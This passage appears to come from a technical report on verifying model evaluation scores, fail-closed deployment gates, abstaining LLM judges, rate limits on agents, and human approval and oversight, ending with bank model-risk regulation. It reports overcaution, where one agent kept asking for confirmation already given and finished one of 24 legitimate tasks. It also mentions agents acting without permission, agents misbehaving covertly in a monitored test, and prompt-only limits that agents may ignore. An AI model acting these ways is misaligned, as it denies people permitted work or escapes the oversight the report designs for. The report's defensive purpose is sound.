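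### A record attached to each score

A program that receives only "81.2%" can't check it. The record should include where the number came from, how many items it covers, how many were missing, the versions of the model, test and code, and a confidence interval. Freshness and completeness checks already need most of these fields. Storing them takes little effort, but a record can be wrong, and even an accurate one doesn't fix a bad measurement.

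RADAR's records add a field for the share of the source that the program has inspected, which lets the program treat a missing value as an error in one case and as uninformative in another.

A language model may fail to use a recorded count of missing replies. Yang and colleagues added reliability labels such as "high" or "low" to altered search results. When models were instructed to consider the labels, they adopted wrong answers from results labeled "low" 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for "high". Without that instruction, the labels had no statistically significant effect. A fixed rule that rejects any score with more than five missing replies will use the count every time.

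### Planting faults to test the checks

A check that never raises an alarm may be working properly on a healthy system, or it may be broken. Operators can find out by deliberately causing the fault it is meant to detect and seeing whether it reacts. Wu's operators adopted this practice. When they planted a violation for a new check and it failed to react, they discovered that 67 of their checks had been running empty code for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but the code was in another, so the program ran nothing, met no error and reported a pass each time.

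In another case, the summary of the checks counted only those with the status "fail". Checks that had crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and reported that every rule held. A further check is needed to confirm that every check returned a verdict, and it should count a missing verdict as a failure.

The fault-planting program also needs testing. Before collecting data, Kraishan confirmed on every task that his program planted nothing in the fault-free runs, planted each fault exactly once in the others, and did not change the underlying files or bookings when it altered a returned value. Without the first check, correct alarms about faults planted by mistake could have been counted as false alarms.

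Planted faults can cover only what somebody has thought of. Wu's review of 15 incidents reflects the same limit. The checks prevented none of the incidents in advance, and fully or largely blocked 87% from recurring. The 87% is a judgement by the people who wrote the checks, not a count of stopped recurrences. Wu calls such audits regression engines, meaning that they stop old faults from returning but can't be expected to predict new ones.

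To look for new ones, the operators also ran 16 destructive scenarios, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators had added more checks in response to the blind-spot scenarios. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of possible faults, catching all 16 would be consistent with missing up to 17% of all such faults.

How a team records a lesson affects whether the fault comes back. Wu's operators repaired a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight others. After they turned a lesson into a scan of the entire codebase, they recorded no recurrence during the study. But new safeguards can also fail. One program compared the intended job schedule with the actual one and had permission to correct differences. A bug made it create duplicate entries three times.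 The operators then made their audits read-only.

### A set of checks for the nightly job

The nightly deployment job from the start of this report tests the model on 1,000 questions and deploys it if it scores above 80%. The limits below are illustrative, and a real team would set them from its own records.

| Check | Rule | Fault it would stop | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The result carries tonight's run number and the fingerprint of the model due for release | Yesterday's 81.2 left in a variable | Very little |
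| Completeness | At least 995 replies arrive, and missing replies count as wrong | 400 timeouts | Reruns when the network is poor |
| Format and range | All counts are whole numbers, and correct ≤ received ≤ 1,000 | Text or impossible totals | Misses plausible errors |
| Known answers | The harness also grades 20 stored correct replies and 20 stored wrong ones, and gets all 40 right | A grader that passes everything | Misses faults that affect only other questions |
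| Recomputation | A second person's script gets the same score from the raw replies | A wrong denominator | A second program to maintain |
| Drift | The score, reply length and language are within their usual variation | A sudden change in the model or harness | Some false alarms |
| Second measure | A calibrated LLM judge grades replies to 200 recent customer requests | A question set that no longer matches customers' needs | Human labels for the judge |
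| Held-out questions | The model passes 300 questions that its developers and their agents can't read | Tuning to the 1,000 familiar questions | New questions every few months |

The completeness check would stop the release on the night of the timeouts. The record should show a range of 49.2% to 89.2%, rather than 82%, to cover every possible result for the 400 missing replies.

On the ordinary night, 812 of 1,000 replies were correct and none were missing. The model might pass every check in the table, but the 95% interval around its score runs from about 78.8% to 83.6%. If the team wants no more than a 5% chance of releasing a model whose true accuracy is only 80%, it should require at least 821 correct replies. Alternatively, it could use about 3,000 questions, and a score of 81.2% would then be just enough. Both figures are valid only if the questions are independent.

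Once a week, a person should also read 50 replies in full, with their grades. If the harness grades 10% of replies wrongly, the reader has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong grade. If it grades 1% wrongly, the chance is 39%. The reader may still notice problems the grades don't cover, such as correct answers in the wrong language.

The team can test the arrangement each month on a copy of the job that has no access to customers' servers. It could delete 400 replies, restore an old result file, shift the answer key by one row and disable one of the checks. Each of these faults should prevent the copy from deploying. The team should also run the copy without any faults, because unnecessary stops add up. If each of the eight checks wrongly stops the job on 1% of nights, independently of the others, the job will stop needlessly on about 28 nights a year.

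## Limits on what may follow from the number

Some wrong scores will pass every check. If the nightly job's answer key contains a misunderstanding shared by everyone who wrote the other tests, the job could deploy a bad model with all eight checks satisfied. The team can still limit the damage by restricting what the job may do, how fast it may act, and which irreversible steps it may take.

The table lists eight such limits for the nightly job and other work the same team might hand to software. The figures are illustrative.

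| Limit | Trigger | State it leaves behind | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | A required check crashes or returns nothing | The old model stays in service | A good model arrives a day late |
| Abstention | A judge's confidence is below its cutoff | The answer has no grade and waits for a person | A few minutes of that person's time |
| Staged release | Errors in the first group exceed a limit | 1% of customers have the new model | A slower release, with two versions to support |
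| Delayed deletion | A filter flags a document | The document stays in quarantine for 30 days | Storage |
| Rate or spending limit | The 200th paid call, or $500 | A half-finished task and a list of completed steps | A large but legitimate task waits for a bigger budget |
| Automatic stop | Complaints double within an hour | The agent can read data but not change anything | All of the agent's sound work stops too |
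| Rollback | An automatic stop, or a person's order | The old model returns, but the new one's messages and records remain | Customers lose a real improvement |
| Separate approval | An agent proposes something hard to undo | The proposal stays pending | Delay, and a reviewer's attention |

### Refusing when a check is missing

A gate fails closed if it blocks an action whenever a required check is missing or has failed, and fails open if it lets the action through. The difference can be a single line of code. The rule "deploy unless a check reports a failure" allows deployment when the checks crash, whereas "deploy only if every check passes" blocks it.

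Jarmak found gates in her own systems that failed open. She had built a queue to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make, but some scripts bypassed it when a component was missing. Another rule required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing any code, but it stopped applying when a program it needed wasn't installed. Her remedy is to remove each component in turn on an isolated copy of the system, then try approvals, rejections, timeouts and every alternative route to the action. A rejected action must fail on every route. These are one engineer's cases, so they don't show how common the fault is.

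Refusing to act can be unsafe. If the nightly job refuses to deploy a new version, customers keep a working model, but any security hole the new version would have closed stays open. A team therefore has to decide what should happen when each action is blocked, and it may need an emergency bypass. Jarmak proposes recording, for each use of the bypass, who is responsible, the reason, how far the exception extends, what evidence was available and what must happen afterwards.

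### Making actions smaller and slower

For a fault that no check catches, a simple formula gives the largest possible loss:

largest loss = actions per hour × loss per action × hours until someone notices

Suppose an agent refunds customers whose complaints it scores as justified. It is allowed to issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each, and staff check the account once a day. A faulty score could cost $24,000 before anyone sees it. A cap of 100 refunds a day would reduce that to $5,000. But if ten agents each have that cap, the possible loss is $50,000, so the cap should apply to the account rather than to each agent.

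Something outside the agent must track its usage, because a limit that exists only in the prompt is an instruction the agent may not follow. Ahmadi Achachlouei drafts limits of 300 seconds, 16 tool calls, one retry, $5 and 150,000 tokens per run for an agent that helps check a bank's models, but his software does not yet enforce them. He calculates that the token limit would end a run before the $5 limit did unless tokens cost more than $33.33 per million, so at lower prices the spending limit adds no protection.

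Staged release limits harm in a similar way. If a new model reaches 1% of customers on the first day, 10% on the second and 50% on the third, a fault that someone notices on the second day has affected at most 10% of them. If nobody notices the fault, the stages only delay the harm, so each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear.

Some actions can be replaced with reversible ones. The quality filter that flagged 59,000 documents, 49,500 of them good, could quarantine them instead of deleting them, and an agent can save a message as a draft instead of sending it. Partnership on AI says that irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications, need the most reliable controls. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

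Jarmak recommends that a team state in advance whether an automatic stop pauses one action, the whole run, everything in one code repository or every agent. If the scope is too wide, one doubtful case blocks unrelated work, but if it is too narrow, the agent builds further steps on the doubtful one before a person rejects it.

A stop can also interrupt an action halfway. For example, an agent might send a payment and stop before recording it. Its replacement would then find no record and pay again. In the design Jarmak describes, the agent first records what it intends to do under an identifying number, and the replacement reuses that number. The payment service can then recognise the repeat, if its developers built it to.

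Rollback can't recall messages that the new model has already sent, and the old program may misread newer data, as happened at Knight. A team can check for such misreading beforehand by rehearsing the rollback on a copy of the newer data.

### Declining to grade the uncertain cases

A judge that must always give a verdict will give one even when it is close to guessing. The alternative is to let it abstain, which means withholding a verdict and passing the case on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this out as an algorithm for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers:

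1. Estimate how confident the judge is in its choice.
2. Use cases that people have labelled to find the lowest cutoff at which the judge still agrees with them often enough.
3. Accept the verdict if the confidence reaches the cutoff. Otherwise pass the case to a stronger judge, and abstain if the strongest one isn't confident either.

Getting a reliable confidence estimate takes more than asking the model for one. When GPT-4 acted as a judge on one benchmark, the average gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with people was about 22 percentage points, whether researchers used the model's internal probability or a number it stated. The gap fell to less than 10 points when they prompted it five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results.

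For the second step, Jung and colleagues used about 500 labelled cases. They started with a very strict cutoff and lowered it gradually. At each level, they counted how often the judge disagreed with people among the cases it would accept, and calculated an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They stopped before the bound exceeded the tolerated rate. With a tolerance of 10% and a 90% confidence level, 5 disagreements among 100 accepted cases give a bound of about 9.1%, so the cutoff is acceptable. With 6 disagreements, the bound is about 10.3%, which is too high.

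They tested the algorithm on two datasets, one of summaries and one of chatbot conversations. They randomly split the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times.

| Method | Summaries: share graded | Summaries: runs reaching 90% agreement | Chats: share graded | Chats: runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 grades everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its stated probability at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
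| GPT-4, with a cutoff fitted to the labelled cases but no margin for chance | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full algorithm with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The full algorithm reached the target in at least 90% of runs, as guaranteed. Most of that reliability came from the margin for chance. A cutoff fitted to the labelled cases without this margin misses the target about half the time, although it grades about as many cases. To meet the guarantee, the full algorithm left 44% of the summaries and 37% of the chats without a verdict.

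The judges are old, but taking confidence at face value failed again in a later test. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 judge with a cutoff set this way missed an 85% target in every run on two of four datasets.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that lets the judge decide more cases. With a 10% limit on errors, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 to a total, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. A cutoff that accepts 100 cases may therefore include 9 errors, where the other algorithm allowed 5. The stricter bound holds, with 90% confidence, for the labelled sample the team has, while the looser one holds on average over all the samples the team might have drawn, so a team with an unlucky sample can exceed it. In tests with a 10% limit, the average error rate among accepted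 verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9%. If no cutoff meets this requirement, the judge fails closed by abstaining on everything.

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Badshah and colleagues also change how they measure confidence. They ask about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which is nearly undecided.

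### Where the guarantees stop

Both guarantees concern agreement with human labels, so they inherit any mistakes in those labels.

The new cases must also resemble the labelled ones as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this condition by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others, and the algorithm still reached its targets in more than 90% of runs. That is encouraging, but each group mixed answers from several models, so the average could hide errors on individual models. In Fiedler's comparison of two individual models, a shared calibration made a wrong ranking worse. The test by Jung and colleagues also offers no reassurance about a judge that people are trying to fool.

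Cases the judge leaves without a verdict still count toward the overall rate. Suppose a judge grades 630 of 1,000 answers and passes 567 of them, or 90%. If people then find that half of the other 370 are correct, the overall rate is 75.2%, even if the judge made no mistakes. A report that gave only the 90% would repeat the error of the night with 400 timeouts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and flags the case for human review if that doesn't help. But the researchers did not implement the review and excluded the flagged cases from the automatic evaluation, so their guarantee does not cover how well people handle them.

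People may also find the escalated cases hard. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each chat, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on the cases the algorithm graded, and 81.5% on the cases it passed over. A single reviewer's answer to an escalated case is therefore weaker evidence than the same person's answer to an ordinary one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The judge first draws up a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks a winner only if it can certify the choice. If it can't, a reviewer could start from two or three candidates instead of ten.

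### Agents that lose marks for asking

An agent can hold off on an action as well as a verdict, for instance by asking which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the usual measures discourage this, and calls the resulting tendency to go ahead without the necessary information or permission "compliance bias".

AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, grades changes to a database by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record's number correctly scores the same as one that checked it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses steps for checking may run out. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

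A guess that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 points on average under such a scheme, while a question that uses up the remaining steps earns nothing. Subtracting a point for each wrong action would lower the guess's average to −0.4 and make asking the better choice. The bias isn't always towards action, though. On another benchmark, τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

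Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three reasons for an agent to pause. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for that detail by name. If it can't confirm the current state of a system, it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. If nobody has authorised a consequential step, it should describe exactly what it is about to do and request approval.

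The study tested seven models in 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent should have paused and 24 in which it had everything it needed. The agents ran with no policy, with a written instruction to pause, or inside a program that checked each tool call before carrying it out. The table shows results for four of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of legitimate tasks completed.

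| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Checks before each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 legitimate tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Under the same instruction, Gemini improved on both safety and task completion. A team therefore can't predict how such an instruction will affect its own agent, and a safety figure alone wouldn't show a drop in completed tasks.

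The experiment is small and favours the checks. A language model expanded 24 handwritten scenarios into the full set, so many scenarios are closely related. The checks also look for the same three gaps the scenarios contain. They would stop a deployment that nobody had approved, but would let through an approved deployment based on a plausible but wrong score.

### Too many requests for approval

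One objection to frequent requests is that people stop reading them. Jarmak calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms for every million such actions. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. A team that can't spare those hours will skim the alarms, fall behind or switch the monitor off.

A 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak describes, provides some support for asking people less often. Sending people only the cases that a monitor had flagged improved the detection rate by about 15% over having them oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment concerned agents that misbehaved covertly in a test environment, so it is weaker evidence about an engineer who has approved routine releases every day for a year.

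Making approval more demanding can also help. In another experiment that Jarmak cites, with 199 participants, interruptions that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but explanations of the answer didn't. Participants gave the most effective interruptions the worst ratings, so a team that judged its approval process by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

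Both results support making only a few requests, each just before an action becomes irreversible. The team then depends on the monitor to choose the right cases, so people should also review a random sample of those it didn't flag.

### What the reviewer needs

In Jarmak's design, an escalation includes the outcome at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, which of them is recommended, and why the system can't decide alone. It must also state who owns the decision, what evidence supports the alarm, what is on hold and what will restart it.

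On the night of the timeouts, the message might read: "The release of the new model is on hold. 400 of 1,000 replies are missing, so its score could be anywhere from 49.2% to 89.2%. Policy allows five missing replies. Do you want to rerun the test, cancel the release or grant an exception? I recommend rerunning the test. The old model stays in service until you answer." The message would also link to the log and the raw replies.

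Reviewers who see the system's recommendation first tend to accept it, so including one may weaken their review. For a consequential decision, the system could show the evidence and ask for the reviewer's choice before revealing its own.

The reviewer must be able to reject the action, narrow it, demand more evidence and decide when work resumes. Approval should apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw, and any material change should require a new decision. Jarmak draws on a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024) that sets four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant evidence, be free to exercise judgment, and intend to do the job. Impossible deadlines and default approvals undermine the freedom to exercise judgment. The framework has no experimental validation, but a team can directly test whether the reviewer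 can change the outcome by sending a real rejection through the system and checking that the action stops.

Many official oversight arrangements may fail such a test. Jarmak cites a study that compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such systems. The study concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require of them. Naming a reviewer who lacks the necessary powers gives the organisation someone to blame but doesn't make the decision safer.

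### Separating proposals from approvals

An agent that both measures a model and approves its release can turn one mistake into an action. Ahmadi Achachlouei's design for banks prevents this by restricting what the agent may write. It can propose findings, requests and tests, but it can't approve a model, set the severity of a finding or close it. If the system fails to save a decision, the case stays pending. A workflow without any language model continues to run the required tests, so the bank can switch the agent off at any time and, even if it does so by mistake, lose only the agent's suggestions. The permission controls are still a proposal.

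A second model can check whether the user has authorised an action, but it needs to be kept separate from text that could manipulate the first agent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend a guard model that reads only the user's latest message, which is unlikely to contain such text. In their experiment, however, the guard read the whole conversation, so the results don't test this recommendation.

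Teams will want to relax these controls once an agent has a good record. Jarmak would do this separately for each type of action, since hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. She cites a practitioner's proposal to remove approval once people accept about 95% of an agent's proposals without changes, but the article reports no measurement behind that number. The record also has to be long enough to estimate the acceptance rate reliably. With 19 unchanged approvals out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, and with 95 out of 100, as low as about 90%. Approvals depend on the reviewer as well as the agent, so the team should also count how often it later had to reverse an approved action. For irreversible actions with wide effects, Jarmak would keep human approval however good the record.

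### Rules for banks and credit scores

Banks have managed unverified models for longer than most organisations. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on the subject, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes all of SR 11-7, though some commentators describe it as replacing most of it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

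The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model earlier, sound practice includes telling those affected about its limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed.

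This guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so a credit model could be covered while the rule that compares its score with a threshold is not.

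Generative and agentic AI are outside the scope too, because the regulators consider them new and rapidly changing. A bank must choose controls for them under its own risk management. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the regulators promised to request information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

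Ahmadi Achachlouei notes that the European Union classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

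EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores but doesn't grant or refuse the loans. A company that only supplies the number can therefore be responsible for a decision that somebody else formally makes.
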